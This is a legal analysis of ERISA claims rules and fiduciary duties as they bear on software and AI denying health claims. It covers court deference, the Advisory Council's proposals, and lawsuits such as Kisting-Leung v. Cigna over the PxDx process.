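The Affordable Care Act rules keep the Labor Department's procedures and add to them. The federal departments responsible for health coverage first issued these rules in the Federal Register's *Interim Final Rules for Group Health Plans and Health Insurance Issuers* (2010). The rules cover most employer plans, but not "grandfathered" ones that have changed little since the law passed in March 2010.

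According to the Council, one addition bars a plan from basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a reviewer is to support denials. This rule would plainly prohibit a bonus for each denial, but it is less clear whether it covers a bonus for each completed case, which rewards speed, since accepting a proposed denial may be quicker than contesting it. The Council heard testimony that some clinicians received bonuses for denials, volume and speed, but insurers disputed this and the Council could not verify it.

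The limit protects the independence of individuals, so it offers little protection when software makes the decision. An administrator must not promote a nurse for denying more scans, but it can adjust a program to deny more scans without violating the rule's wording. The company that sets the program's criteria may still profit from denials, even though the software has no salary or career to protect and is therefore less biased than an employee. A participant would have to challenge those criteria under ERISA's general fiduciary duties.

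According to the Council, a second addition requires the plan to continue an approved course of care while an appeal is pending. For example, a worker can keep attending approved physical therapy sessions while she appeals a decision to cut them.

The rules also set the terms of external review. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) provides a federal process for plans not subject to a state one, including most self-funded plans. A patient generally has four months after the plan's final denial to request external review. An independent review organization then considers the claim without deferring to the plan. Its decision, which binds the plan, is normally due within 45 days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent.

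The federal process covers denials that involve medical judgment and a few other categories, such as retroactive cancellations of coverage. It does not cover an ordinary dispute over whether a stepchild is eligible. For medical denials, it gives patients a decision-maker whom neither the employer nor the administrator controls. But a patient must normally finish the plan's own appeals first.

### When courts defer to a plan's decision

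A worker who loses her appeals can sue, but the judge may uphold the denial even while disagreeing with it. This follows from *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), a severance pay case in which the Supreme Court drew on trust law to hold that a judge should normally consider a denial afresh. But if the plan document gives the administrator discretion to decide eligibility or interpret the plan's terms, the judge should defer to the administrator.

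Employers responded by writing that discretion into their plans. Where it applies, the judge asks whether the denial was reasonable. If the records could support either approving or denying the MRI, the plan wins.

In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an insurer that both decides and pays disability claims has a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh along with the other circumstances. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less if it has taken steps to promote accuracy, such as separating its claims staff from its finance staff. An insurer could argue that using software is one of those steps, since software has no stake in the outcome. A patient could reply that employees concerned with savings chose the software's settings, and ask for the records of how they chose them.

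Neither opinion considered what happens when software exercises the discretion. The argument for deferring anyway is that the plan gave discretion to an administrator, and the administrator chose to use software, much as it might use a printed guideline or an outside physician. Judges also generally review the plan's final decision, so if a fiduciary examined the MRI request afresh on appeal and consulted a radiologist, the judge has a human judgment to consider, whatever produced the first denial.

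That reasoning fails when nobody exercised judgment at any stage. An employer gives an administrator discretion to weigh facts and interpret unclear terms. If software issued the first denial and the appeal reviewer approved it without opening the file, nobody used that discretion, so a judge has no exercise of it to defer to. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit refused to defer in a comparable case, *Shelby County Health Care Corp. v. Majestic Star Casino* (2009). It considered the denial afresh because the hired administrator had made it, although the plan gave discretion to the employer.

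An administrator would answer that its software is part of its own operations, not a separate decision-maker. That answer is convincing if an employee used the software to reach a conclusion, but much less convincing if the employee only approved a list.

A judge might avoid deciding whether software can exercise discretion by looking at whether the plan followed the claims procedures. If it did not, the patient can sue without completing the plan's appeals. The regulation's provision on disability benefits adds that such a claim counts as denied "without the exercise of discretion by an appropriate fiduciary", and the Affordable Care Act rule uses the same words for health claims. A patient could argue that an appeal reviewer who adopted the software's answer failed to give a fresh review, and that the plan was no longer entitled to deference.

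Courts examine how insurers reach their decisions. In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit found that Anthem's process for denying coverage violated ERISA, according to Mondaq's *Benefits Counselor* (2026). A judge should defer to a denial only when the record shows that a person with authority considered the patient's claim before the plan's decision became final. Employers also have reason to want that record, since it makes their denials easier to defend.

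### The Advisory Council's proposal

In December 2024 the ERISA Advisory Council recommended that the Labor Department require appropriate medical expertise for any initial determination that involves medical judgment, as the rules already do for appeals.

Witnesses had told the Council that reviewers often worked outside their fields, as when a foot surgeon judged a request for spinal surgery or a pediatrician judged a gynecological claim. They also said that people with no medical training reviewed some claims, and that such mismatches often led to wrongful denials. The testimony came largely from patient advocates, and the recommendation includes no figures on how often this happens.

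The proposal can be read in two ways. The Council's summary describes the existing rule as requiring people with clinical training to make the medical judgments on appeal, but the regulation requires only that the fiduciary consult such a person. If the department copied the appeal rule, a claims examiner could ask a physician for advice, disagree and deny the scan. If it adopted the summary's version, a clinician would have to make the medical judgment. An employer that uses the Council's proposal as a model should state which version it means.

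Cost is the main objection. A plan that consults a spine specialist on the first denial must find a different one for the appeal, because the regulation bars it from using the same professional twice. The Council recognized this difficulty and asked the department to consider when a second professional should be necessary. A plan could reduce the cost by having a general physician screen requests and sending only the likely denials to a specialist.

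The Council considered AI separately and concluded that it can clearly help speed approvals, but that using it for denials without adequate human oversight can be a problem. Its summary calls for standards on AI in claims and appeals, but the full recommendation covers only disclosure. The Council did not ask the department to prohibit denials by software.

None of this binds the department, and the Council's report carries a notice that its contents do not represent the department's position. Federal law requires the Council to meet four times a year, but it had not met since President Trump took office in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL Benefits Advisory Council Pause Sows Doubts About Its Fate* (2025). The department also kept some of the Council's 2024 recommendations off its website for about six months.

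Bloomberg Law's *DOL Benefits Advisory Council’s Silence Leaves Future in Doubt* (2026) reported that by February 2026 five of the Council's 15 seats were vacant and the department had not proposed anyone to fill them. Two Democratic members of Congress, Scott and DeSaulnier, asked the department's inspector general to investigate, citing a report that the Council had no plans to meet in 2026.

### The Labor Department's position on AI in claims

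The Department of Labor appears to have issued no guidance on AI in claims decisions. KFF found none in a May 2026 review, and the department's later guidance on health plans has dealt with other matters. National Law Review's *New DOL Guidance Reiterates Key Priorities for MHPAEA Enforcement* (2026) describes a September bulletin on mental health coverage, and Mayer Brown's *DOL Issues Enforcement Alert Advising Plan Sponsors To Ensure Their Health Plan* (2026) describes a November alert on errors in directories of doctors.

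The September bulletin confirms that plans may use proprietary clinical guidelines, as long as they apply them no more strictly to mental health care than to other medical care. An administrator could breach that requirement if its software screens requests for psychiatric treatment more strictly than requests for surgery, whether or not the software uses AI.

The department has challenged automated denials in at least one case. According to KFF, it alleged that a large claims administrator violated its fiduciary duties and the claims rules by automatically denying claims in bulk, without evaluating whether each was medically necessary. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The case ended in a settlement, which does not set a rule for other plans.

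The department's enforcement priorities for 2026 also include checking whether plans automatically deny emergency claims solely because of the diagnosis code, according to Mondaq's *DOL Enforcement Priorities Change In 2026* (2026). Federal law requires plans to judge those claims by what a sensible layperson would have thought at the time, so chest pain can qualify as an emergency even if the final diagnosis is heartburn. The priority covers only emergency care and applies equally to simple fixed rules and AI models.

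Enforcement cases are unlikely to settle the wider question soon. According to the consulting firm Aon, a 2026 bulletin from the department told its staff to give clear notice of how it interprets ERISA and to avoid using enforcement to make policy. The bulletin also said the department would keep enforcing the claims rules. Investigators can therefore still pursue bulk denials like those in the settled case, but they have less room to argue that the existing rules forbid software to issue any first denial.

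The department also has limited means of finding violations. In a November 2025 letter, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats cited a 2016 finding by the department's inspector general that the responsible agency had no direct knowledge of claim denials in any plan it oversaw. They added that only about 3% of ERISA health plans file the annual report that might supply such data, and that the agency had lost more than 20% of its staff. Bracken (2026), in *House Dems want DOL’s benefits agency to answer for ‘drastic’ enforcement cuts*, reported that committee Democrats raised the staffing cuts again in October 2026.

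## The prudence argument for keeping people in charge of denials

The claims regulation probably allows software to issue a first denial, so the stronger legal argument for having a person decide comes from section 404(a)(1) of ERISA, which sets fiduciaries' duties to plan participants. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Fiduciary Considerations Raised By the Use of AI in Group Health Plans*, calls the application of those duties to AI "largely unknown", so employers have to reason from older cases, many of them about retirement savings.

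### The duties in section 404

| Duty | What a fiduciary must do | Bearing on a denied claim |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act solely in the interest of participants and their families, to provide benefits and pay reasonable plan expenses | A fiduciary may not refuse a scan to save the employer or the administrator money |
| Prudence | Use the care, skill and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters | A fiduciary needs a sound way of deciding claims |
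| Diversification | Spread the plan's investments to limit the risk of large losses | Almost none |
| Following the plan documents | Apply the plan's terms as far as they are consistent with ERISA | A fiduciary must pay for a scan the plan covers and refuse one it excludes |

Prudence means acting as an expert would, so a benefits manager who knows nothing about spinal imaging cannot defend a careless denial by pleading ignorance. The manager has to find someone who knows the subject.

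Reviewers have a duty to follow the plan documents, so approving an excluded treatment out of sympathy is a mistake, as is denying a covered one. Brandon Long, a benefits lawyer, and two people who had managed a self-funded plan told the ERISA Advisory Council that if a plan makes an exception for one patient, it should amend its terms so that everyone can have the same benefit.

### The argument in outline

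The argument for having people decide denials has four premises:

1. Deciding a claim is a fiduciary act whenever the decision calls for discretion.
2. Under ERISA a fiduciary must be a "person", and software is not one.
3. A prudent fiduciary must be able to examine the reasons for a decision.
4. Wrongful denials fall on participants, who seldom appeal.

The argument is that if all four premises are true, a qualified person should decide any denial that calls for discretion. McDermott Will & Schulte comes close to this position when it warns employers that leaving critical denials to opaque AI models risks a breach of duty. The premises are largely sound, but they justify less than a general ban on denials by software.

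### Claim decisions as fiduciary acts

The Supreme Court's decision in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) seems at first to contradict the first premise. A doctor at a physician-owned health maintenance organization (HMO) found an inflamed mass in Cynthia Herdrich's abdomen but made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at one of the HMO's facilities. Her appendix burst. Herdrich argued that the HMO had breached its fiduciary duty by rewarding its doctors for limiting care. The Court rejected the claim because the doctor had made a single decision about both what care Herdrich needed and what the plan would cover, and it did not believe Congress meant such mixed decisions to be fiduciary acts.

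In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the Court confined that ruling to decisions by the treating doctor or the doctor's employer. Ruby Calad, one of the patients in the case, left the hospital after surgery because a Cigna nurse decided Calad did not meet the plan's criteria for a longer stay. The Court explained that a coverage decision is generally a fiduciary act even when it draws on medical judgment. An administrator's employee who reads a worker's notes and refuses a back scan is in the same position as the Cigna nurse.

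The premise is therefore secure for medical necessity denials, but less so for others. A 1975 Labor Department bulletin excludes from fiduciary status anyone who does purely ministerial work under rules made by others, and it lists claims processing as an example. This gives administrators some basis for calling their work ministerial. Karen Handorf, who spent more than 25 years at the department before representing participants, urged the Council to seek an amendment clarifying that administrators are fiduciaries.

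The ERISA Advisory Council made a narrower proposal that covers only decisions involving discretionary clinical judgment. It would leave out a dispute over whether a stepchild counts as a dependent, although that can require as much discretion as a decision about a scan. The council also urged the department to keep filing court briefs that treat administrators as fiduciaries where the facts support it.

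Some administrators have little discretion. The Council described National Employee Benefits Administrators, which mainly serves union-employer plans, as a nonfiduciary administrator. If a plan's trustees write the criteria and decide every doubtful claim themselves, the company they hire mostly does clerical work. Morgan Lewis explains in *Strengthening Fiduciary Hygiene* that fiduciary status depends on what people do, not on their titles, so a contract that calls an administrator "ministerial" does not settle whether it is a fiduciary.

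If an administrator's staff chose the rules for a program that denies claims, they used discretion that affects every claim it later denies, and the company should answer for that as a fiduciary. Automation makes the ministerial argument more tempting, because a program that follows fixed rules has no discretion and the administrator could claim that its denials involve none. That defense is stronger for an administrator that only runs criteria the employer wrote.

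### Software is not a person, but a company is

ERISA's definition of "person" covers individuals, partnerships, corporations and several other kinds of organization, but not software, so software cannot be a fiduciary. An insurer is a corporation, and when it uses a program to deny coverage for a scan, the denial is the insurer's own, just as it would be if a clerk had typed the letter. The definition therefore identifies who is responsible for the denial without requiring that a human made it.

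Section 405 of ERISA lets fiduciaries assign their responsibilities to other "persons", so an employer cannot appoint a program to decide claims and treat the responsibility as transferred. An administrator also cannot escape responsibility for a bad denial by blaming the model it bought. Morgan Lewis likewise advises employers that fiduciaries "cannot simply delegate their responsibilities to machines".

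A supporter of human review might answer that a company can exercise judgment only through people. That is a good reason for a judge to give less weight to a denial that nobody considered, but it does not by itself make the denial imprudent, because employees can also exercise judgment when they choose, test and correct a program.

### Examining the reasons for a denial

McDermott Will & Schulte argues that the monitoring ERISA requires is "extremely challenging" because AI models are opaque. An employer that cannot learn why a tool denied a scan cannot tell whether the tool applied the plan's terms, or whether it denies patients with a certain condition more often than it should. The firm also doubts that any current model can become fully reliable, and would like independent bodies to certify vendors' systems.

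Fiduciaries already rely on people whose reasoning they cannot fully follow, such as actuaries and medical specialists. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a case about the valuation of company stock, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit said that before relying on an expert's advice, fiduciaries must investigate the expert's qualifications, supply complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is reasonable in the circumstances.

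An employer could ask the same of software. Its qualifications would be test results on the kinds of claims the plan receives, not a vendor's overall accuracy figure. Complete information would mean the tool reads the clinical notes as well as the billing codes. To justify continued reliance, someone would have to check a sample of the tool's denials regularly and after each update. Morgan Lewis recommends hiring experts to understand how a tool works and auditing it for bias, such as repeatedly recommending whichever benefit option costs the employer least. An auditor of claims software could similarly check whether wrongful denials are most common where they save the most money.

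None of this requires a fiduciary to trace how a model produced each answer. But a fiduciary can question an expert. A radiologist who advises against a scan, for example, can say what would change her mind. A language model can also write a fluent explanation, but it may not match how the model produced the answer, a problem that programs with fixed rules don't have.

At a minimum, the claims regulation requires a plan to give specific reasons for a denial. If a tool produces only a score, its operator cannot meet that requirement unless a person works out the reasons. The need to examine reasons therefore rules out denials by opaque tools, but not by every kind of software.

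### When the software makes fewer mistakes

Courts judge prudence mainly by how a fiduciary reached a decision. In Law360's *3rd Circ. ERISA Ruling Stresses Process Over Perfect Returns*, lawyers at Nixon Peabody interpret a recent decision involving Quest Diagnostics as confirming that a sound process defeats a legal claim even if the investments did not perform perfectly. The Supreme Court has also told judges to allow for the range of reasonable judgments a fiduciary may make. That approach does not prescribe a method for deciding health claims, so an employer that carefully tested an AI tool could argue that using it was prudent.

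The argument for letting a program deny claims would be strong if the program did better than people. Suppose a panel of specialists decides 1,000 past scan requests, and the employer checks the decisions of the administrator's reviewers and the program against the panel's. The reviewers wrongly denied 50 requests and the program wrongly denied 20. An employer that ignored this result and kept the old process would have trouble showing that it had acted prudently.

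The result does not yet show that the program should work alone. The employer needs to know who the 20 patients are, because if most of them have rare conditions, the program is making its mistakes where they do the most damage. Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told the ERISA Advisory Council that a good system needs clean and varied training data, and people to find and correct its failures.

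The employer should also compare the program alone with the program plus a reviewer who examines only its proposed denials. If the program proposes 120 denials, including the 20 wrong ones, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews will take 30 hours and cost $3,000 at $100 an hour. If the reviewer catches 10 of the wrongful denials but also approves 5 scans, at $900 each, that the plan does not cover, the total cost is $7,500, or $750 for each patient who gets a scan the plan owed her.

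Many employers would think $750 a reasonable price for correcting a wrongful denial. If the reviewers catch only one error, the price rises to $7,500, and if they approve whatever the program proposes, the plan pays $3,000 and corrects no errors. The prudence argument therefore supports human review only to the extent that reviewers find mistakes.

### Patients who do not appeal

Because few patients appeal, the first decision matters more, and an appeal often comes too late to prevent harm. The Council cited a Commonwealth Fund survey in which 60% of adults who had a coverage denial said it delayed their care. ERISA generally allows a patient to recover only the benefit, so the administrator does not pay for a condition that worsened while she waited. A prudent fiduciary takes more care with a denial because the patient will bear the harm of a mistake.

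Other safeguards could protect people who do not appeal. Steve Butterfield of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society suggested to the Council that plans appeal denials automatically. He said Medicare Advantage plans do this, but they must send a case to an outside reviewer only after upholding their own denial, so the patient still has to file the first appeal. Tschider proposed letting patients choose a human reviewer for their appeal, auditing AI decisions, and reimbursing people when an audit finds that a plan wrongly denied their claims.

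An audit that reimburses patients works well for bills, since money can repair most of the harm, but it does little for a patient who never had the scan. An automatic appeal helps her more, but an ordinary pre-service appeal can take 30 days. The plan could shorten the wait by having a person review every denial the software proposes before telling the patient, but that would already be human review of first denials. The fourth premise therefore supports the conclusion well for care that has not yet happened.

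### Spending the plan's money

Fiduciaries owe duties to all participants, including those who will need care next year. In *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that trust law requires a trustee to preserve assets for future claims and to treat beneficiaries impartially. Money a plan spends on reviewers, or on scans its terms exclude, is not available for other members' care.

This is a good objection to reviewing everything, including 50,000 correctly applied copayments, but a weaker one to reviewing medical denials. The duty of loyalty permits reasonable administrative expenses, and $25 to review the denial of a $900 scan is not obviously excessive. An employer also cannot count savings from wrongful denials as conserving assets, because the plan owed that money. The proper comparison is between the cost of the reviewers, including their mistaken approvals, and the value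 of the mistakes they prevent.

The people who run a plan can also learn from a person's decisions. The National Coordinating Committee for Multiemployer Plans, which represents plans that unions and employers sponsor together, told the Council that appeals help trustees find inadequate plan terms and change them. If a program applies an outdated exclusion correctly 300 times, someone has to look at the results to question whether the plan should keep it.

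### Writing AI decisions into the plan

An employer acts as a fiduciary when it runs a plan, but not when it decides what the plan will offer. In *Lockheed Corp. v. Spink* (1996), the Supreme Court compared an employer that amends its plan to a settlor, a person who sets up a trust and owes no fiduciary duty in choosing its terms. An employer could try to use this freedom by stating in the plan document that software will decide every imaging request under published criteria. Employees who objected would be challenging the plan's design, to which the duty of prudence would not apply.

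Business groups take a broad view of this freedom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Amicus Brief Navarro v. Wells Fargo Co* argues that ERISA protects employers' discretion to tailor benefits. A federal ruling in New York, *Stern v. JPMorgan* (2026), also helps them. Employees had complained that the bank mismanaged the drug benefit in its self-funded plan. According to JPMorgan's *Answer* (2026), Judge Rochon found that they had mostly challenged the benefit's design and structure, rather than matters of fiduciary oversight.

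A plan document cannot cancel the duty of prudence. Fiduciaries must follow the document only where it is consistent with ERISA, a limit the Supreme Court applied in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), a case about a retirement plan invested in the employer's own stock. An employer may exclude back scans. If it promises to cover medically necessary ones, someone has to use reasonable care in deciding which scans are necessary, and section 503 still guarantees a full and fair review of denied claims. Choosing the software, giving it the right records and checking its results are also part of running the plan, whatever the document states.

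The same freedom lets an employer require human review. Once the requirement is in the plan document, fiduciaries have to follow it, and a participant who thinks it wastes money would be challenging the plan's design. An employer that wants people to decide denials therefore has a stronger legal position if it writes the requirement into the plan than if it relies on a general duty of prudence.

### Delegating claims to an administrator

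Section 405 of ERISA lets a fiduciary assign claim decisions to another person or company if the plan document allows it. A fiduciary that chooses the delegate prudently and has good reason to keep it is generally not liable for the delegate's mistakes. According to Morgan Lewis, the Labor Department regards hiring a service provider as a fiduciary act in itself.

The duty continues after the employer signs the contract. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), employees sued because their retirement plan held expensive versions of mutual funds when cheaper ones were available. The employer had chosen some of those funds too long ago for the employees to sue over the original choice, but the Supreme Court held that fiduciaries have a separate, continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones. If the same duty applies to claims vendors, an employer that approved an administrator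 in 2022 cannot rely on that review after the administrator installs a new model in 2026.

In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), a lower court had dismissed a suit over costly retirement investments partly because employees could choose good ones from the same menu. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because fiduciaries must judge each investment on its merits. The case suggests, by analogy, that a careful appeal does not excuse a careless first denial. The analogy is imperfect because an appeal, unlike a menu of funds, exists to correct mistakes, but it is persuasive where most patients never appeal.

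An employer can also be liable for its administrator's breach. Section 405 makes one fiduciary responsible for another's breach in three situations:

- It knowingly takes part in the breach or helps to hide it. An employer might ask the administrator to refuse more scans than the plan's terms justify.
- Its own failure of duty makes the breach possible. An employer might never ask how the administrator decides claims, and so miss thousands of denials that nobody examined.
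- It knows of the breach and makes no reasonable effort to remedy it. An employer might receive an audit showing unread denials and file it away.

Ignorance does not protect an employer under these rules. McDermott Will & Schulte warns that a plan risks violating fiduciary standards if it delegates claims without asking whether and how the administrator uses AI. The firm advises employers to list the tools in use, review test results at regular committee meetings, and keep records of what they asked and decided. It also acknowledges that administrators have significant leverage in negotiations and will probably resist detailed AI terms. An employer that asks, gets a refusal, and compares other administrators has still acted more prudently than one that never asked, even if both end up with the same administrator.

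### Self-funded and insured plans

A self-funded employer may gain from a wrongful denial it has a duty to prevent. If its own committee decides final appeals, the committee is the fiduciary for those denials and cannot pass the blame to the administrator. But a self-funded employer also has the most control, since it writes the plan document and can tell the administrator who must decide denials.

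In an insured plan, the insurer is usually the fiduciary for claim decisions. The employer must still choose the insurer prudently, but it has less access to claims data and less say over procedures. Courts are reluctant to hold employers liable for decisions they did not make. According to Law360's *Employer Didn't Control Benefits In Death Case, 3rd Circ. Says*, an appeals court rejected a man's suit over his late wife's life insurance because her employer had no control over whether the benefits were paid. The case was not about health coverage, but an employer whose insurer wrongly refuses to cover a scan would probably make the same defense.

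An employer with an insured plan can therefore meet its duty of prudence mainly by asking about human review before it buys or renews the policy. An employer with a self-funded plan can do more, so it should expect to do more.

### Suits against employers

Participants have so far had little success suing employers over how they oversee health plans. The three leading cases concern drug costs, not denials. In each, workers alleged that their employer let a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that processes drug claims and negotiates prices, charge the plan too much.

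In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed one of these suits, *Navarro v. Wells Fargo & Company*, for the second time. The workers alleged that the bank's plan paid its benefit manager $135.81 per participant in administrative fees in 2022, while a railroad workers' plan paid the same company $19.86. The court held that the workers lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury that the employer caused and a court could remedy, so it did not decide whether paying the higher fees was imprudent. The workers had received every benefit the plan promised. The plan also gave Wells Fargo sole discretion over workers' contributions, so lower drug costs might not have reduced what they paid. Groom Law Group, in *Second Case Regarding Prescription Drug Costs Dismissed*, called the ruling a "decisive victory for employers".

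A New Jersey federal court had dismissed similar claims in *Lewandowski v. Johnson & Johnson* in November 2025, also for lack of standing (Bloomberg Law, *Johnson & Johnson Gets Dismissal of Drug Benefit Plan Claims*, 2025). Both cases are on appeal. Briefing in Lewandowski ran through the summer (Georgetown Law, *Lewandowski et al. v. Johnson & Johnson et al*), and the company was still sending the Third Circuit new arguments on October 22, 2026 (Woolston, *J&J Says Justices' Denial Backs Tossing Fee Suit At 3rd Circ*, 2026). Elletson reported in September that business groups had urged the Eighth Circuit to uphold the Navarro dismissal (*Biz Groups Ask 8th Circ. To Nix Wells Fargo ERISA Suit*, 2026).

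The JPMorgan employees did somewhat better. Mealey's *Prohibited Transaction Claims Survive In ERISA Suit Over Prescription Costs* (2026) reports that the judge found they had standing but let them proceed only under ERISA's rules on prohibited transactions. Those rules restrict dealings between a plan and the companies that serve it, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for reasonable payment for necessary services. JPMorgan has since asked for judgment without a trial and filed its last brief on the request in July, according to Georgetown Law's *Seth Stern et al. v. JPMorgan Chase & Co. et al*.

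A worker who was wrongly refused a scan would avoid the main weakness in the Wells Fargo case because she would claim that her plan denied her a promised benefit. ERIC, a trade group for large employers, emphasizes that the Wells Fargo plaintiffs make no such claim.

But she would face a different obstacle, because a fiduciary who breaches its duties must repay the plan's losses, and a wrongful denial leaves the plan with more money. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota wrote that someone suing for breach of fiduciary duty must show actual injury both to herself and to the plan. She could sue for the benefit instead, without proving any breach, but winning would pay for one scan and leave the employer's oversight unchanged. ERISA also allows participants to seek an order stopping an illegal practice, which would suit a demand for human review better if a court accepted her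 own injury as sufficient. Suits over automated denials, such as Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, have been against insurers and administrators.

The Wells Fargo ruling also weakens an objection employers may raise to human review, that its cost would increase workers' contributions. The bank's workers argued that overspending had increased their contributions, but the court called the connection speculative because the employer sets contribution amounts. Human review does add cost, but an employer with that discretion decides how much of it workers pay.

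### What prudence requires

Prudence generally supports human review of denials, but requires it only in some cases. An employer can prudently let software deny payment for care received after the recorded end of a patient's coverage, if someone audits the results. But an employer that knowingly let an opaque and untested model deny medical care would probably breach its duty, because it could not explain the denials, it would have no evidence that they were right, and patients would bear the consequences.

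The harder case is a tool that gives specific reasons and has done well in tests on the plan's own claims. ERISA does not clearly forbid an employer from letting such a tool deny medical requests, and an employer with good records of its testing would have a respectable defense. But its position would be unusual. The law compares a fiduciary with a prudent person in a similar role, and few large-group insurers told state regulators that they were even exploring AI to review requests for possible denial. Common practice does not prove that a method is prudent, but an employer that departs from it needs good evidence.

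Few employers are likely to have that evidence, since administrators control most of the data. Until they do, having a qualified person decide medical denials is more prudent and easier to defend. Legal prudence depends on the circumstances at the time, so this could change. If careful tests showed that reviewers rarely improved on a tool's denials, a fiduciary would have to justify the cost of keeping the reviewers.

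## Lawsuits over automated denials at Cigna, UMR and UnitedHealth

Workers have had little success suing employers over how they oversee health plans, but suits against the companies that process claims have gone further. Judges have let patients pursue allegations that Cigna and UnitedHealth used software to make decisions the companies had promised to leave to medical staff. The Labor Department also sued UMR, an administrator that UnitedHealth owns, for denying claims in bulk. None of these cases has gone to trial.

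### How PxDx matches a procedure to a diagnosis

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action filed in a California federal court in July 2023, concerns a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which Cigna uses on bills for care that patients have already received. Each bill has a code for the procedure and at least one for the diagnosis. According to Cigna (2023), software checks whether the diagnosis makes the procedure medically necessary under the company's published coverage policies. If the codes match, Cigna can pay without further review. If they do not, a company doctor can deny the claim along with many others.

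This method is weak because a code may leave out the reason for a test. Suppose a policy covers an ultrasound for women with a family history of ovarian cancer, and a doctor's office enters only the code for abdominal pain. The doctor's notes mention the family history, but the software compares only codes, so it finds no match. A reviewer who opened the notes would probably approve the claim.

Company documents obtained by ProPublica showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "we literally click and submit" and that 50 denials took about 10 seconds (quoted in Becker's Payer Issues, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

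At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 72 doctors working full-time for the whole two months. Five minutes is a modest allowance, as a former EviCore doctor said she had four minutes for each case.

The average may hide some claims that Cigna's doctors examined properly. But in 100 hours they could have spent five minutes each on only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, even if they spent no time on the rest. If ProPublica's figures are right, nearly all of these denials fail the tests that a reviewer must see the record and have time to disagree.

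### Cigna's account

Cigna disputes most of this. Its motion to dismiss called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. The company says PxDx cannot deprive anyone of care because the review happens after treatment. It also says most patients owe nothing extra even when it denies a claim, but it has not said how many do owe something.

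A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims. That is compatible with the 300,000 denials in two months that ProPublica reported. If those denials were 1% of claims, Cigna would have handled 30 million claims in that time, or fewer than two for each of the 18 million people it covered.

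Cigna also denies that PxDx is artificial intelligence or an "algorithm", and describes it as a simple sorting technology that the company has used for more than a decade. Cigna is probably right that PxDx is not AI, since it appears to follow fixed rules. Its objection to "algorithm" is weak, because an algorithm is any definite procedure for turning inputs into a result, and comparing codes with a list is such a procedure.

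In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx both to speed up payment and "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". That admission may matter more than the dispute over terminology, because the patients allege that their plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity.

Cigna's argument about cost is stronger. Alan Muney, Cigna's former chief medical officer, helped develop PxDx. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, Cigna cited his explanation that the process let it "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny". The patients allege that PxDx let Cigna deny claims it used to pay. Both accounts suggest that without PxDx, Cigna would often have paid these small bills without reading them. Even at $100 an hour, which is low for a doctor,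 five minutes of review costs about $8, which can be a large share of the price of a routine test.

An employer could reasonably let software deny coverage for a test that the plan excludes, if the codes are enough to show that the exclusion applies. But the employer should then describe the process accurately and not tell members that a doctor makes the decision.

### Which claims survived

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed on March 31, 2025. The six patients had made three kinds of claim.

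| Claim | What the patients wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits due under ERISA | Payment of the denied bills | Dismissed for all six |
| Breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA | Mainly an order to stop using PxDx this way | Survived for Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas |
| Violation of California's unfair competition law | A similar order, and the return of money | Dismissed for Rentsch and the three patients who lacked standing; otherwise survived |

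The claim for benefits failed because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for example, cited a Cigna coverage policy that treats certain ultrasounds as medically necessary, but the judge held that the policy is a guideline for deciding claims, not part of the plan. A patient suing for benefits therefore has to cite a term in the plan itself, even if the administrator used a different document to decide the claim.

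Kisting-Leung, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow also lacked standing to challenge PxDx. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, said under oath that patients receive a separate letter when Cigna denies a claim through PxDx, and that none existed for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence to contradict her. The judge therefore found that PxDx had not caused their denials, and Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, no longer has a claim in it.

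A wrongful denial is enough of an injury for a patient to sue for the benefit. If she suspects that software denied her claim and wants to stop the automated process, she also has to connect her own denial to it. This is a serious obstacle because the administrator holds most of the evidence.

Rentsch's plan allowed three years to sue for benefits, and he sued too late. ERISA sets a separate deadline for fiduciary claims, generally six years after the breach or three years after the patient actually learned of it, whichever comes first. In their complaint, the patients acknowledged that a 2016 letter to Rentsch had mentioned PxDx, but he said he understood what Cigna was doing only when he read the ProPublica article in March 2023. The judge held that receiving the letter did not prove actual knowledge, so he let the fiduciary claim continue.

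The judge also accepted that the patients could seek an order changing how Cigna handles future claims. He treated this remedy as distinct from paying one person's bill, which would not change the process. For people who want human review, this may be the most useful part of the ruling after the part on medical directors. It suggests that a patient whose claim went through an automated process can challenge that process without proving that the plan lost money, although Cigna still argues in its answer that the patients' legal claims are barred because the plans lost nothing.

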